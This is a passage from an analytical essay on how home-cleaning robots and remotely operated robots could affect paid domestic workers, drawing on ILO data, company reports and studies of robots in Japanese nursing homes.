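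Women's income may matter as much as design. In Japan, households are more likely to own a dishwasher when the woman earns more, while the man's income makes no difference. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report no such pattern for air conditioners, computers or mobile phones. Women seem to buy the machine that saves them work once they can afford it, which suggests a robot is most likely to reach women who already have good jobs.

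The British Academy's *If robots steal our jobs, will they also take out our trash* takes the hopeful view that automating housework could narrow the gap between men and women, both at home and at work, provided that the people who now clean for a living find other good jobs. The estimate for one family shows how the hopeful and critical arguments can both be right. If the mother minds the robot alone, she gains about 23 minutes a day, but she goes from doing twice as much of this work as the father to doing two and a half times as much.

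## What would happen to people who do housework for pay?

Some families already pay a domestic worker to clean, cook or look after relatives in their home. The ILO counted 80 million domestic workers in 2025, up from 75.6 million in 2019, according to Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026). Africa accounts for nearly all of the net increase. Domestic workers hold about 2.2 per cent of the world's jobs, the same share as in 2019.

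Women make up 77.2 per cent of domestic workers. The ILO estimated that 11.5 million domestic workers, or about one in six, were migrants in 2013. About 83 per cent of all domestic workers work informally, without effective protection under labour law or social insurance. On average, domestic workers earn 53.3 per cent of other employees' monthly wages, and the gap has widened since 2019. More than a third work at least 49 hours a week, while others work very few hours, often for several households.

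Domestic work accounts for a far larger share of women's employment in some regions than in others. According to the ILO (2021), a third of employed women in the Arab States were domestic workers, compared with 11.3 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean and 1.6 per cent in Europe and Central Asia.

### Robots instead of cleaners

A family has a reason to replace its cleaner once a robot can do the same work for less, but in the United States robots still cost more. If Tau's remotely operated humanoids work at half human speed, a customer pays about $60 for work that takes a person an hour, compared with an average of $33 for a cleaner.

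Robots are even further from replacing workers in poorer countries. Suppose a family pays a live-in worker $400 a month for 49 hours a week, or just under $2 an hour. By the earlier estimate, the hardware alone costs $5 per working hour when many homes share a robot. Bonnet, Carré and Vanek (2022), in *Domestic Workers in the World*, found that 82 per cent of domestic workers lived in developing and emerging countries. Most of them are therefore safe from replacement by robots for some time because their wages are low.

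China is the most likely exception, because its cities have both robot makers and many cleaners. The booking platform 58.com, X Square's partner, has a network of more than 4 million domestic workers and serves over 45 million families, according to a company statement in Utusan Malaysia's *X Square Robot and 58.com Launch China's First Home Cleaning Robot Service* (2026). If robots became cheaper, such a platform could replace cleaners by sending robots to more of its bookings, without any family dismissing a cleaner.

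Many cleaners would probably lose hours before they lost jobs. A family whose robot tidied and vacuumed might keep its cleaner for the bathroom and kitchen but ask for a visit every two weeks instead of every week. A cleaner who makes a living from six or seven households could lose a lot of income if a few of them did this, and the loss would not appear in unemployment figures.

The closest historical case is the fall in the number of American servants between 1900 and 1950, as appliances spread. Appliances were probably not the only cause, since women also gained access to better jobs in shops, offices and factories then. Cleaners who lost work to robots would suffer much less if they also had better jobs to go to.

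### Customers who never had a cleaner

Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, describes its target market as people who have rarely or never used a cleaner, and argues that a cheaper service could expand demand, according to Humanoid Guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid cleaning service in San Francisco*. The market has room to grow, since most American households don't use a cleaning service. If all of a robot's customers came from those households, no cleaner would lose work.

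At the launch, Koch was describing the customers Tau wanted, and the company has not shown that its actual customers match that description. The Chinese evidence points more to curiosity about the robot than to demand for cleaning. A supervisor who came with the robot says in *China's X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen* (Hu, 2026) that most customers are interested in the robot itself. Some make videos, and others want their children to see a robot at work. These customers may never book again, and they probably didn't cancel a cleaner.

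A cheap robot would also attract people who already have a cleaner, because a company can't easily offer low prices only to those who don't. More households would pay for cleaning while robots replaced some cleaners, and the effect on jobs would depend on how much human work each robot visit still needed.

### Cleaners with a robot beside them

X Square's service pairs the robot with a human cleaner. In March, Shenzhen Daily wrote that the robot did the labour-intensive work, including sweeping. But Hu, who reported on a test booking in May, writes that the robot couldn't sweep, mop or clean corners, and took about six minutes to arrange four books.

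AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes a visit to a Beijing flat by Lin Meiqiong, a 56-year-old cleaner, and a robot. The robot did the lighter work, picking up rubbish and folding clothes from the sofa, while Lin scrubbed the floor on her knees. The robot took several minutes to fold a pair of trousers. Lin said it had reduced her workload a bit, and she did not seem worried about her job: "Compared with people, it's obviously still not quite there."

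A better robot would let a cleaner serve more homes. Suppose each home takes three hours of cleaning and half an hour of travel, so a cleaner can do two in a seven-hour day. If a robot did half the cleaning, each home would take the cleaner two hours including travel, and the cleaner could do three and a half in the same day. The number of customers would then have to rise by 75 per cent to keep every cleaner in work.

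The robot would also have to finish before the cleaner left. A robot that needs six minutes for four books could do about 15 jobs of that size in the hour and a half that the cleaner would now spend in each home. If it hadn't finished, the cleaner would have to wait or leave it with the customer.

For now, pairing a cleaner with a robot takes more labour than ordinary cleaning. An X Square engineer helped the robot into the Beijing flat, so two people went to a home that normally needs one. A customer reported a price of 74 yuan in March, and by May it had doubled to 148 yuan. That is about what a regular cleaner costs, so the company would have to pay for the robot and the engineer itself. X Square accepts this because it wants the recordings.

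### What happened in Japanese nursing homes

No one has measured how home robots affect cleaners' jobs, because there are too few of them. The nearest evidence comes from Japanese nursing homes, which have used robots alongside care workers for about a decade.

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About a quarter had at least one robot. The most common kind monitored residents and alerted staff when someone fell or got out of bed. Others helped staff lift people, helped residents move about, or kept them company.

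Directly comparing nursing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a home that can't find staff may buy robots for that reason. Eggleston and colleagues instead used differences in government subsidies. From 2015, some Japanese prefectures began paying part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Some planned to subsidise many more robots per nursing home than others. If those plans had no other connection to staffing, the researchers could estimate the robots' effect by comparing staffing in prefectures that planned more subsidies with staffing in those that planned fewer.

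One study estimated that robots raised the number of care workers in care homes by 28 per cent and the number of nurses by 39 per cent. All of the growth was among non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits, with no clear change in regular staff. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from about 12 per home. Homes with robots were also less likely to report a problem keeping staff.

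These effects look too large for machines that mostly monitor beds. In the direct comparison, homes with robots had only 3 to 8 per cent more staff. Eggleston and colleagues argue that this comparison understates the effect, because homes short of staff are more likely to buy robots. But the government fixes the prices that nursing homes charge, custodial homes are 97 per cent full, and robots did not raise revenue growth. A home could hardly afford a quarter more staff on about the same income, unless many of them worked short hours. The survey counted workers, not hours, so total paid hours may have risen much less than the number of workers.

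In the 2021 version, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also reported that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, and took this as a sign of lighter work.

A later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), followed the same nursing homes over time and recorded which tasks the robots did. It again found more staff and better retention in homes that adopted robots. Care workers moved towards tasks that need a human touch, and residents had fewer pressure sores and spent less time under restraint. However, homes with mobility robots had more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more for themselves.

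The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a care home that was introducing three types of robot, and found that they gave staff more tasks, removed some of the skill from the job and raised costs. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), Wright argues that such machines also leave less room for relationships between staff and residents. According to a list quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, staff had to move the robots around, clean them, start them up, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them during use and put them away afterwards.

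Both accounts could be right. If robots make extra work, a nursing home needs extra people, so Eggleston and colleagues would find more staff whether the robots helped or got in the way. The drop in retention problems suggests that they helped on balance. So do the researchers' survey results from 2020, in which more than 85 per cent of managers agreed that lifting robots reduced physical strain, though this is weaker evidence because managers don't do the lifting. The type of robot probably matters too, since a machine that staff must wheel from room to room needs much more attention than a sensor by the bed.

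A private home differs from a nursing home in ways that mostly make replacement easier.

| | Japanese nursing home | Private home with a cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Mainly care of frail people | Mainly housework |
| Workers | About 80 staff | Usually one |
| Labour supply | Severe shortage | Often plentiful |
| Legal minimum of staff | One care worker or nurse per three residents | None |
| Robots studied | Single-purpose | General-purpose |

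Japan's care sector had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the rest of the economy, so a care home manager whose robot saved an hour of work had a strong reason to keep the worker. Legal staffing minimums were less important than they might seem, because the average care home already had far more staff than the rules required. A family that pays a cleaner by the hour has no such hiring shortage to give it a reason to keep the cleaner.

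The nursing homes are a better guide to home care for old people. A paid carer who visits a frail person could leave the dishes and the bed to a robot, and spend the time washing, dressing and talking to the person. But carers with several clients would have to do the extra chores on Wright's list in every home, without colleagues to share them.

Robots did not seem to take migrants' jobs in the nursing homes either. Homes with robots were more likely to employ immigrants, but the link disappeared when Eggleston and colleagues used the subsidies to isolate the effect of robots. Some managers who can't find staff may turn to both robots and immigrants.

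### Cleaning from a distance

Eggleston and colleagues call care tasks "virtually non-offshorable", because the worker has to be where the resident is. Teleoperation removes that requirement for any task a robot's hands can do, and it has created a new kind of domestic worker who cleans kitchens remotely.

PYMNTS reports that Tau's operators are employees who have passed background checks and work from the company's own building in San Francisco. They avoid the bus rides, the chemicals and most of the kneeling of cleaning in person, but they have much less privacy than a cleaner alone in a flat. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, argued that its service is safer than a human cleaner because the company monitors every operator, according to Fortune (2025). Neither company appears to have published its operators' pay.

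The German start-up MicroAGI pays data collectors about $20 an hour to wear cameras while they do chores, according to Entrepreneur's *This Startup Will Clean Your NYC Apartment for Free*. This is slightly more than the median American housekeeping cleaner earns. The company reports that more than 10,000 people in 15 countries earned over $5 million in total in the first quarter of 2026. That averages about $500 each, or 25 hours of work at $20 an hour, so for most of them it is a sideline.

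MicroAGI also offers New Yorkers free cleaning if they let it film the work. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, told the BBC that technology built on such recordings could one day put cleaners out of work (EPIC, *Why an AI company cleaned my New York City apartment for free*, 2026). Teleoperators are in the same position, since companies use recordings of their work to train the software meant to replace them.

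How many operators a service needs depends on how many robots each can handle and how fast the robots work:

operator hours per useful hour = 1 ÷ (robots per operator × speed)

Like the earlier estimate, the table assumes half human speed, a wage of $17.07 an hour and hardware at $5 an hour, and leaves out the same overheads. The last column shows the amount of cleaning that customers would have to buy, compared with now, for operators to work as many total hours as the cleaners they replaced.

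| Robots per operator | Operator hours to replace 100 cleaner hours | Cost per useful hour | Cleaning needed to keep paid hours the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $44 | Half as much |
| 5 | 40 | $17 | 2.5 times as much |
| 10 | 20 | $13 | 5 times as much |

Teleoperation creates work when each slow robot needs its own operator. An operator takes two hours to do what a cleaner does in one, so the service can't yet undercut cleaners without losing money. At five robots per operator, the service would cost about as much as a cleaner's wage alone, without travel or agency fees, so cleaners couldn't keep their customers by accepting a modest pay cut. About 16 per cent of American households use a cleaning service. If robots did all of that work, keeping paid hours steady would require about 40 per cent of households to use a service at five robots per operator, which is ambitious, and 80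 per cent at ten, which is hard to believe.

Five robots per operator would require much better software than Tau has. Suppose each robot needs a person 8 per cent of the time, the share implied by Weave's laundry-folding trial. With five robots, two or more would need help at once about 5 per cent of the time. With ten, this would happen 19 per cent of the time, and a robot might have to stop mid-task and wait. If each robot needed help half the time, two would be enough to keep an operator busy.

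Moving the operators' jobs abroad would cut costs even if the software didn't improve. If an operator in another country earned $3 an hour, a useful hour of robot work would cost $16 with one operator per robot, slightly less than with an American operator watching five robots. The lower wage would save $28 per useful hour if each operator ran one robot, but less than $3 if each ran ten. Companies therefore have the most to gain from moving these jobs now, while robots are bad at working alone, but this is also when the work is hardest to do from far away.

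Operating a robot from overseas adds delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a command from Manila to San Francisco and the returning picture take at least 110 milliseconds in total, and more on a real network. Tau's software already handles balance, so the delay would mainly affect the hands. This might not matter for picking up socks, but it would for washing glasses. Customers may also object, since Tau promises vetted staff in its own building and would find it harder to give the same assurance about a contractor's office overseas.

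Operating robots remotely would let domestic workers take jobs abroad without leaving home. In its 2026 statement *We Care for the World. Who Cares for Us?*, the International Domestic Workers Federation asks who cares for domestic workers' children when their mothers "must leave them behind to earn a living". A woman in Manila who cleaned Californian kitchens by remote control could live with her children. But she would probably earn a Philippine wage, and she would have to work at night to clean during the Californian day, since 9 a.m. in San Francisco is midnight in Manila for most of the year.

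### What would protect a worker who lost the job

The British Academy's hopeful view of automated housework depends on displaced cleaners getting security and good work, but most domestic workers already lack both. According to IDWF's *There is no Social Justice without Decent Work for Domestic Workers*, labour law completely excludes 36.1 per cent of them, and half have no legal right to social security. Only 6 per cent have every kind of social insurance in practice. A typical cleaner who lost work to a robot would therefore get no notice, severance pay or unemployment benefit.

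Formal jobs would do the most to help domestic workers who lose work to robots, because unemployment insurance and retraining schemes generally cover only registered workers. The main international standard on domestic workers' rights to decent conditions is ILO Convention 189, adopted in 2011 and ratified by forty countries. Ratification is especially low in Asia, which has the most domestic workers, and in the Arab States, where domestic work makes up the largest share of women's employment.

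Migrants have more to lose than local workers. Where a visa depends on a single employer, as it does for many domestic workers in the Gulf states, a worker replaced by a robot could lose her right to stay as well as her wage. Some countries also bar migrant domestic workers from joining unions. Relatives at home would lose income too, because many migrants send back much of what they earn. A visa that let workers look for another employer would reduce the harm with little downside for the host country, and would help workers with abusive employers whether or not robots arrived.

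Domestic workers' organisations have said little about home robots. In October 2026, the IDWF demanded ratification of the convention, fair wages, social protection, safe conditions, the right to bargain collectively and equal rights for migrants. In early November, more than 40 of its leaders met governments and employers in Montevideo. The talks covered digital platforms, among many other subjects. They ended without agreement on a proposed roadmap, according to IDWF's *15 Years After C189* (2026). These priorities are reasonable, since informality affects 66.5 million workers now and robots affect hardly any.

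The National Domestic Workers Alliance in the United States has gone further on AI in general. It wants workers to help govern the technology, bargain over its effects and share in the wealth it creates, according to Bridgespan's *How Communities Led the National Domestic Workers Alliance's Use of AI* (2026). In 2025 it launched Ask Aya, a chatbot that explains workers' rights and coaches them to negotiate pay. Applied to robots, its demands could mean a fee for cleaners whose work trains the machines, or a say in how many robots one operator has to watch. Bargaining is difficult for cleaners because each works alone, often for several families. It would be easier for Tau's operators, who share an employer and a building.
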